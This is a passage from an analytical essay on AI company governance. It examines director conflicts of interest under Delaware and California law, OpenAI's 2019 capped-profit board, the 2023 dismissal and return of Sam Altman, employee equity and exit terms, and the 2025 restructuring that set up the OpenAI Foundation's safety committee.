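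The director is therefore still legally disinterested, which gives the director a second protection. Under section 365(b), directors meet their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Approving a release that the safety team only wanted to postpone would almost certainly meet this standard.

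Even if directors failed to balance the three interests, they would probably not have to pay damages. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, provided that the directors had no conflict and the company's founding document, its certificate of incorporation, does not set a stricter rule. A court could still order the company to change course.

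Directors of a PBC owe no duty to the people it is meant to benefit, and the public cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

The gap between those two thresholds is large for a valuable lab. At OpenAI's reported 2026 value of $852 billion, 2% of the shares in an unlisted company would cost about $17 billion. Greg Brockman's stake of about 3.5% would be enough, but the shareholders most able to sue would also have the most to gain from a release. Once a lab is listed on the stock market, a modest pension fund can meet the $2 million threshold. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made its balancing duty much easier for outsiders to enforce, though they would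 still have to overcome the protections in section 365.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. It does not have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

If the director instead voted to delay the model and an investor sued over the lost profit, section 365 would protect that vote as much as a vote for release.

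### Charities

In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets.

Suppose the lab belongs to a charity whose purpose is to make AI safe and beneficial, and the charity's board has the final vote on the release. The director owns the same $50 million of shares in the lab. The $5 million gain would now go to the director personally, while the people the charity serves would get none of it and bear part of the danger. That is probably a conflict of interest in law as well as in everyday speech.

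A lawyer for the director could reply that the charity also owns shares in the lab, as the OpenAI Foundation does with its 26% stake, so the director and the charity would both gain. This argument would be fairly convincing for a vote on the price of a share sale. It is weaker for a safety decision, because the charity's purpose is not to become rich, and a release could raise the value of its shares while defeating the purpose it holds them for.

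The director would usually disclose the shares and leave the decision to the others. The Internal Revenue Service, which grants American charities their tax exemption, publishes a sample policy under which a person with a conflict leaves the room for the discussion and the vote. Charities do not have to adopt it, but many do.

Enforcement is the law's weak point. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and members of the public generally can't sue them either, so enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general, who oversees thousands of charities with a small staff. California also lets a charity's director sue fellow directors for self-dealing or for breaching the charitable trust, as Chief Justice Guerrero's opinion in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) explains. The court held that a director who loses their seat during the case can continue it. Otherwise, a board could end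 the lawsuit by voting out the director who brought it.

Section 5227 of the California Corporations Code also requires that no more than 49% of a charity's board be "interested persons". An interested person is anyone the charity has paid for services in the past year, not counting reasonable directors' fees, or a close relative of such a person. The definition does not cover share ownership, so a board on which every director owned $50 million of shares in the charity's subsidiary could comply.

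The limit probably does not bind the OpenAI Foundation. Section 5227 is part of California's code on nonprofit public benefit corporations, which governs charities formed under California law, and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general can still supervise charitable assets in the state, and used that authority to negotiate the MOU with OpenAI. OpenAI lists nearly all of the Foundation's directors as independent, so the board would easily meet the limit if it did apply.

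### Serving on two boards

A director can also have divided loyalties without owning any shares. *Weinberger v. UOP*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1983, is the classic case. Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two people who sat on both companies' boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study found that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment, and Signal offered $21. Nobody showed the study to UOP's other directors or to its minority shareholders, for whom the $3 difference was worth about $17 million in total.

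The court held that Signal's buyout of UOP's minority shareholders was unfair. A person who sits on two boards owes each company full loyalty. The 2025 changes to section 144 would not have protected Signal. A majority owner buying out the minority now needs both approval from a disinterested committee and an informed vote of the other shareholders, unless it can prove that the deal was fair. UOP had no such committee, and its shareholders voted without seeing the study.

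*In re Trados*, a 2013 decision of the Court of Chancery, applied the same idea to venture capital. Several directors of a software company also worked for funds that held its preferred shares, which entitled the funds to be paid before the ordinary shareholders. When the company sold for $60 million, the preferred shareholders received about $52 million, managers received most of the remainder under a bonus plan, and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. The court found that the directors from the funds had a conflict, because an early sale suited the funds while the ordinary shareholders might have done better by waiting. The directors still won because the court found that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale, so the outcome was fair.

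*Trados* also shows an exception to the principle that owning shares does not in itself give a director a conflict. If a lab's investors hold different kinds of shares, a release or a sale might benefit holders of one kind at the expense of holders of another. A director who holds the favoured kind then has a conflict, even in an ordinary company.

OpenAI's overlapping directors owe the Foundation loyalty to its mission and owe the company a balance of three interests. This would pose little difficulty under Delaware law if the Foundation owned the whole company, because the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary may simply serve its parent. But other investors own most of OpenAI. If the two boards' interests diverged over the release, an overlapping director could not satisfy both duties by partly meeting each. OpenAI's agreement with California reduces this conflict on safety and security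 by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission. The court in *Trados* also recognised that a director with duties to two organisations has no conflict when their interests align.

The clash is harder to avoid when the Foundation and the company do business with each other. The Foundation counts as a controlling shareholder under section 144 because it can choose most of the board. A deal between the two must therefore be fair unless a committee of at least two disinterested directors or the other shareholders approve it. Being appointed by the Foundation does not by itself disqualify a director from that committee.

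### What the law catches and what it permits

Small changes to the director's circumstances show where the line falls.

| What the director would gain from the release | On the board of a company or PBC | On the board of a charity that controls the lab |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million from a rise in the lab's ordinary shares | No conflict | Probably a conflict |
| $5 million from shares in a chip maker that will supply the model | Conflict | Conflict |
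| A $5 million bonus for releasing the model this year | Conflict | Conflict |
| The goodwill of a chief executive whose shares would rise | Usually no conflict | Possibly a conflict |
| The satisfaction of beating a rival lab | No conflict | No conflict |

The law treats $5 million differently depending on where it comes from, even though the temptation is the same. Even where the table shows a conflict, the sum has to be large enough to sway that particular director, and $5 million might not sway a billionaire. One director's conflicted vote would also seldom undo the decision if most of the board was disinterested.

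Company law is good at catching private deals, boards that never ask about safety, and directors who knowingly break the law. But it lets a well-informed board overrule its safety team and release a model, even if the release will make every director richer.

A lab can set stricter rules for directors than Delaware law requires of an ordinary company or a PBC. Section 141 of the Delaware Code allows a company to set its own qualifications for directors, which could include owning no shares. OpenAI set stricter rules in 2019, when it limited directors' financial stakes and votes.

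## How did OpenAI's original board work, and why was it replaced?

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, every investor and employee who took a stake agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, always came first, even if they lost their entire stake. The Charter's aim is for everyone to benefit from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

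### The 2019 rules

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, a limited partnership. Investors and staff had a claim on its profits but no say in running it. OpenAI capped the returns of both groups and negotiated each investor's cap separately. It capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment because of the risk those investors were taking, and it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress.

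Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. The one example OpenAI gave was a decision to pay money out to investors and employees.

The voting rule was much stricter than Delaware law, which lets directors with ordinary shares vote on almost anything. The hypothetical director with $50 million of shares could have sat on OpenAI's board in 2019, but only colleagues with no stake could have voted on releasing the model, provided the board recognised the release as a possible conflict between profit and mission. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement who would make that judgment.

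The board had eight members at the time. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. One of the five outsiders was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. Because the money belonged to a charity, his position was more like that of the OpenAI Foundation's directors today than a private shareholder's.

The limits on stakes and votes did not apply to staff below the board. OpenAI wanted to attract employees with "startup-like equity", so nearly all the people whose work the board depended on would have money at stake.

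### What had changed by 2023

Microsoft invested in July 2019, four months after the announcement. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that OpenAI said later investors would have different caps. OpenAI had expected those caps to be lower. But in 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the 100-times cap would rise.

Most early investors were probably still far from reaching the cap of 100 times their investment. In November 2023 a group of investors was about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that price, first-round investors would have reached their cap only if they had bought in when OpenAI was valued at less than $860 million. Later share issues, which shrink existing holders' percentages, would lower that figure further.

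In 2023 the nonprofit's directors also agreed to give Microsoft a larger claim on OpenAI's future revenue in return for another $10 billion investment. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about this deal in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning a charitable mission to enrich insiders. Schizer said the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was working from facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. If he was right, owning no shares did not make the directors careful with the nonprofit's money.

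The 2019 limit covered stakes in the partnership itself, so it was unclear how it applied to indirect interests. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged Altman at the trial for not mentioning his indirect interests. Directors had also complained that Altman did not tell them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, which invests in other companies.

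The board had also shrunk. Three outside directors, including Hoffman, left during 2023, and nobody replaced them. By November, according to Fan and Nguyen, the board had three insiders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director by signing a document, without a meeting or a warning. A majority of six is four, so the three outsiders could remove the chief executive only if an insider joined them.

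### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Sutskever was the insider who joined the three outside directors. RTÉ reported that he testified to spending about a year gathering evidence to show the directors a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave him screenshots and records of text messages, and he set out his concerns for the board in a 52-page memo. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Sutskever and the three outsiders signed the document that dismissed Altman on 16 November 2023.

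OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, a Friday. It said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though he was to keep his job at the company. OpenAI also said that its independent directors held no equity in the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

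Altman's departure came at a very bad time for anyone who owned shares. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of stock from employees and other holders, worth up to $1 billion according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If current employees had sold all of that stock, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. NDTV reported that Thrive had not yet sent the money and had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its next steps. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did, according to The Information.

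Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday the directors instead chose a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit and offering jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Microsoft would also accept Altman's return to OpenAI, but only if the directors resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent a repeat, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*.

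On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 500 had signed by that morning, and eventually more than 750 of about 770 employees did. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The remaining directors were ready to find out whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Some investors were considering lawsuits. Late on Tuesday the board gave way, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, along with the economist Larry Summers. The share sale soon resumed.

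### What the directors had against Altman

Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the deal, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The firm also found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

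OpenAI published only a summary, not a full report. The summary came from a committee led by Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to play down the case against him. But the finding that the old board told the truth about its reasons was inconvenient for Altman.

The trial testimony is mostly consistent with WilmerHale's findings. In testimony covered by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not any single act. She had learned from screenshots on Twitter that ChatGPT existed, and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times'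 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she called her own concerns "completely management related".

Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Safety was still an indirect factor, because Altman had allegedly misled the directors about OpenAI's safety processes, among other subjects. Molo also claimed that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Schizer, asked to assume this was true, said no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If directors can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about testing, they can't judge whether a release is safe, so losing trust in Altman weakened their oversight of safety even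 if no particular product worried them.

The episode mainly tested how much power the directors had once shareholders opposed them, because nobody involved was deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

### Did shares outside the boardroom defeat the board?

McCauley testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". On paper it was, since investors had no votes and most directors had no shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers one explanation of why the board was still replaced. Its argument about superstakeholders is that the pressure came through the staff instead.

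Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the share sale was "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the staff letter. If so, an investor with no vote helped write the ultimatum that removed the directors, but no other evidence has confirmed this.

The threat to join Microsoft also appears to have been partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that current and former employees later told Business Insider they had not wanted to work at Microsoft, because they disliked its culture and might lose money. They wanted OpenAI as it had been the week before, with Altman in charge and a valuation of $86 billion.

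In their letter, the staff complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", a passage that Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit* reproduces. They presented it as evidence that the board was unfit. Yet when they took their shares, they had all accepted OpenAI's rule that the mission came first, even if it cost them their entire stake. So the principle already existed when the directors spoke, though they may have been wrong that the mission called for such a sacrifice in November 2023.

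This does not prove that money decided the matter, because the staff had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman, fear for their jobs and anger at a decision that nobody had explained to them. Researchers would usually separate these motives by comparing how often employees with many shares and employees with few shares signed. But more than 750 of about 770 employees signed, leaving too few who didn't for a useful comparison.

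The board might also have lost even if nobody at OpenAI had owned shares. Microsoft could just as easily have offered jobs to researchers who held no shares. Employees had power because they had rare skills and a rich company was willing to hire them all at once. Their shares gave them another reason to use that power. Owning shares also gave them the same goal as investors, because both groups needed Altman back at OpenAI for the share sale to go through at the agreed price.

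### Did the board fail through its own mistakes?

The other explanation is that the directors had enough power but used it badly. WilmerHale found that they acted in a hurry and did not warn important partners, investigate fully or give Altman a chance to respond. They expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee the crisis it caused.

The directors also hadn't made sure that Altman's successor would defend their decision. According to Toner, Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati could best do that herself by telling her team that her own complaints had helped to cause it. Murati never told them, and Toner said "she didn't realize that she was the wind". That criticism may be fair, but the directors could have found out before the announcement whether Murati would defend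 them. Two days after appointing her, they replaced her with Shear, an outsider whom the staff did not know, and the staff's letter listed her replacement among its complaints.

The board's public explanation was too vague to win support. On Sunday it said only that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not tell them what he had done.

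The directors had a reason for secrecy. A long inquiry, or a warning to Microsoft, would have given Altman time to gather support, which he did within a weekend once he found out. They also had only four of the six votes, including Sutskever's, which they could not count on.

A better explanation might have won over some of the staff, but it would not have swayed Murati and Sutskever, who mattered most. They already knew the case against Altman because they had supplied much of it, and both signed the letter demanding that the board resign. Murati's texts from that weekend suggest she was trying to keep the company together. She asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

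The evidence that the board made serious mistakes comes from a review of documents and from sworn testimony. It is firmer than the evidence about the role of money, which consists mostly of timing and what unnamed people told reporters. But poor preparation does not fully explain the outcome. The directors' legal power was never in doubt, yet they lost within five days because staff, investors and Microsoft all preferred Altman. A more skilful board might have lasted longer or negotiated better terms, but it would still have needed the consent of hundreds of employees whose savings depended on the decision.

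Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal. They argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and need outside regulation, Business Insider reported. Taylor and Summers published a reply rejecting their account of events at OpenAI.

The change of directors also mattered for safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people who had left. The new board did adopt a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. In March 2024 it added three members, all experienced leaders of large organisations, and returned Altman to his board seat.

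### Shares as a reason to keep quiet

In May 2024 journalists revealed another way OpenAI's shares could affect safety. The company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which they had already worked long enough to keep.

A long-serving employee could lose most of their wealth this way. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI in 2026, acknowledged at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). An employee would have had to be very principled, or very worried about a danger, to give up that much for the freedom to discuss it publicly.

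Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested shares, and critics accused him of lying. OpenAI said it had never taken vested shares from anyone. It removed the terms from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from their promise.

Here, shares could stop other people from finding out about a risk, whereas in section two's worked example they made a decision-maker more willing to take one. Departing safety researchers are among the few people who can tell outsiders that a lab is cutting corners, and the board had relied on insiders like Sutskever and Murati to learn what was going on. OpenAI's return caps were still in place at the time but did not prevent this, because someone who forfeits a capped share worth $10 million loses as much as someone who forfeits an ordinary share of the same value.

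The exit terms are stronger evidence than the staff revolt that equity can affect safety. OpenAI wrote the link into a contract, so identifying it does not require guessing anyone's motives. It is harder to judge how much the terms mattered in practice, because there would be no public record of an employee who kept quiet because of them.

### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

OpenAI began planning to replace its capped-profit structure in 2024. Its main argument was that training frontier models had become far more expensive than it had expected in 2019, and that investors who could provide such sums wanted conventional equity on standard terms. When the change went through in October 2025, OpenAI said the purpose was to "raise capital and attract and retain the talent needed to advance the mission".

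Pressure from investors had strengthened this argument. In April 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank committed to a $40 billion investment round, and part of the money was conditional on a restructuring of this kind. OpenAI could reasonably reply to its critics that a lab needs enough computing power to build frontier models before it can make them safe.

In May 2025, Altman gave staff a different reason for removing the profit cap. He said a cap had made sense when it looked as if a single organisation might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong labs. The original worry was that one company might capture a vast share of the world's wealth. If competition keeps any lab's profits down, a cap does less to protect the public from that outcome. It also puts a capped lab at a disadvantage, because researchers and investors can go to rivals that offer unlimited returns.

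At the trial, OpenAI played recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders had believed massive outside investment was necessary. McCauley's agreement carries some weight because she had voted to dismiss Altman and had no shares to protect. Campbell disagreed, accepting that OpenAI needed huge amounts of computing power to build commercial products but saying that this computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

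OpenAI's lawyers also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the company, which was worth an estimated $200 billion by then. One of them asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had even more money if its board had done its job.

These are all arguments that OpenAI needed ordinary shares to compete. They leave open whether people who hold such shares will be as careful. Unless investors disliked the cap only because it was complex, their dislike also suggests they thought there was a real chance that their returns would exceed it.

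OpenAI's first plan would have introduced ordinary shares and also ended the nonprofit's control of the company, including the power its directors had used to fire Altman.

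## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring change?

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and replaced their profit shares with ordinary stock. The mission had taken priority over profit in everything OpenAI did, but after the restructuring it took priority only in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors, which it would have lost under OpenAI's first plan.

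### From the first plan to the final one

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund charity in fields such as health care, education and science. Press reports valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts that at 9% to 19% of the company. The range is wide because OpenAI's valuation was rising from $157 billion to a reported $340 billion.

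Two state attorneys general could go to court to stop the plan: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds charitable assets. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

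In April 2025, a group of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees sent both attorneys general an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*. It argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, not to build AGI or pay for hospitals. It said that controlling a leading lab serves that purpose better than any amount of money, so the nonprofit should not give up control even for a fair price. It also warned that the attorneys general would lose their power over the business. Only shareholders could then sue over how the company balanced profit against the public interest, and most of them would want more profit.

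The letter's first argument assumes that the nonprofit can use its control, which the events of November 2023 had put in doubt. But OpenAI was in a weak position to raise that doubt, because Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that these safeguards kept the company focused on its mission. The letter asked why they had become obstacles a year later.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days later, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit's board made this decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's review had been running for seven months, while the open letter had appeared only weeks earlier, so the attorneys general probably influenced the decision more than the open letter did.

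Not For Private Gain replied that the new plan would still change directors' duties. The existing company's operating agreement required them to put the mission above everything else. Directors of a standard PBC have no such duty, even if a nonprofit appoints them, unless the company's certificate of incorporation imposes it. The attorneys general negotiated over the next five months and secured such a duty for safety and security decisions, but not for others.

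OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Sherwood News reported that missing a year-end deadline could have cost the company a $20 billion investment from SoftBank. The deadline probably helped the attorneys general, because even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past the end of the year.

### The old and new terms

| | Before October 2025 | First plan, December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
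|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on returns | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26% at closing, plus a right to more shares |
| Who chooses the company's leaders | The nonprofit's board, which controlled the company directly | Shareholders | The Foundation appoints all directors |
| Which duty comes first | The mission | None; directors balance three interests | The mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
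| Who can stop a release | The nonprofit's board and its safety committee | The company alone | The Foundation's safety committee, as well as the company |
| Who can enforce the mission | The attorneys general | Shareholders | The attorneys general for the Foundation's duties and the new agreements; shareholders for the balancing duty |

The 2% figure comes from press reports in 2023, and OpenAI has never published the real one.

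The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded them. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and decided not to sell it, without breaking a promise to its largest investor. The restructuring ended that exclusion, and the Foundation can now influence what happens to AGI only through its safety powers and its choice of directors. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", though it accepts that the old arrangement would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

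### What the nonprofit gained and lost in money

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps, whose true total OpenAI has not disclosed, limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing above the caps under the old rules, while a 26% stake would give it $260 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones. It would receive the same amount under both at a payout of about $1.35 trillion.

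This leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier stake, later dilution and the warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant is triggered by a tenfold rise in the share price. With no new shares, that rise would take the company from its $500 billion valuation at closing to more than $5 trillion. The warrant would therefore return some of what the nonprofit gave up in the most successful outcomes, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers. The Foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That total included $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant.

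Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit when he decided not to object. Outsiders cannot check that assurance without knowing the old caps and the terms of the warrant.

The change also affects how much risk each side has a financial reason to take. In section two's worked example, the capped investor would accept a 10% chance of disaster, while the nonprofit would gain from release at almost any level of risk. With ordinary shares, both would accept up to 40%. Removing the cap gave investors a stronger reason to hurry but gave the Foundation something to lose in a disaster.

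Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant pushes the Foundation back towards haste, because it pays only if the share price rises enormously by a fixed date. That could bias the people who review releases. The old rules had a similar flaw, since almost all of the nonprofit's money would have come from extraordinary success, but they set no deadline.

### Who owns the shares

When the deal closed, Microsoft held a slightly larger share of OpenAI Group (roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion) than the Foundation did (26%). Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. Microsoft also has interests in OpenAI beyond its shares. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing services from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever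 comes first.

The Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes have almost certainly been diluted since then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. If the $852 billion includes the new money and all of that money buys new shares, earlier holders keep about 86% of their previous percentages. The Foundation would fall to about 22% and Microsoft to about 23%. But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the Foundation would hold about 23%, which fits Not For Private Gain's September 2026 estimate that its stake was worth close to $200 billion.

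CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* reports that Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still gave its OpenAI stake as 27%, worth $135 billion. Those figures date from when the restructuring closed and probably don't describe its current holding, since 27% would be worth $230 billion at the new valuation. A stock market listing could dilute existing shareholders again, and *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026.

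### The Foundation's power over directors

The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares in OpenAI, so dilution does not reduce it. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or weaken the rights attached to them.

Under the California Attorney General's MOU, the Foundation has the "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

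Other shareholders would find it difficult to win such a vote against the Foundation. It holds 26% of the shares, so opposing shareholders would need about 90% of the rest to reach two-thirds, which they could not do without Microsoft. If the Foundation's stake fell to 22%, they would need about 85% of the rest. Even if investors removed a director they considered too cautious, the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

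The Foundation's control therefore depends mainly on the people who exercise it. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. Such a defence can still protect the mission, but it would be just as useful to directors who cared only about keeping their seats.

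Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Both states required the Foundation to have a second such director within a year. Two directors can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, but they can object to a plan without having already approved it at the company. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors do, including all information about safety and security.

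OpenAI says it put the other directors on both boards to avoid "fragmented governance". Serving on both should give them much more knowledge of the business than the directors who fired Altman had. But they may have to review, on behalf of the Foundation, a decision they have already supported at the company.

The MOU deals with this partly through annual training on directors' duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. A lawyer from OpenAI's for-profit business also signed the MOU on the nonprofit's behalf. Neither arrangement is improper, but in both cases the nonprofit relied on staff of the business it was supposed to control.

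### The mission-only clause

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, using a section of Delaware law that lets a certificate change how a board exercises its powers.

The hypothetical director with $50 million of shares could join OpenAI's board, since neither agreement bans directors from owning shares. That director could vote on releasing the model, which the 2019 rule would have prevented, but could not lawfully count profit as a reason to release it.

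A rule that stops directors who own shares from voting is easier to enforce than a clause that stops directors from considering profit, because anyone with the records can check who owned shares and who voted. To show that a director considered profit, an attorney general would need emails, minutes or a confession. A director could also sincerely believe that a quick release serves the mission, because the model will help people or because OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful labs. The clause does not clearly rule out the revenue argument, which treats money as a means to the mission and would favour release in many of the same cases as concern for shareholders.

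The clause still gives directors a very strong defence if investors sue them for delaying a profitable model on safety grounds. It also gives company lawyers a reason to keep sales forecasts out of the papers for a safety decision, which might change the discussion even if nobody sues.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC, a committee of the Foundation rather than the company, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models safely. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", in the words of the Delaware Department of Justice. These thresholds are the levels of danger at which OpenAI's rules require stronger protection. The committee can therefore stop a model that has passed every internal test, without proving that the company broke a rule.

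The restructuring preserved the committee's existing power, which a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board had already described. The California Attorney General also required a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Attorney General's office receives the contract and any important amendments, and OpenAI must warn the office before materially changing the committee's authority.

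Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution is public, so it is unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters a great deal for a committee of part-time directors. If they are too busy or unsure to act, the release is delayed under the first rule but goes ahead under the second.

The committee's other members also lacked Kolter's independence from the company's board, because they had to be Foundation directors, and at closing every Foundation director except Kolter sat on both boards. The mission-only clause covers everything members do on the committee, but these members had other duties as company directors.

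### Where safety ends and business begins

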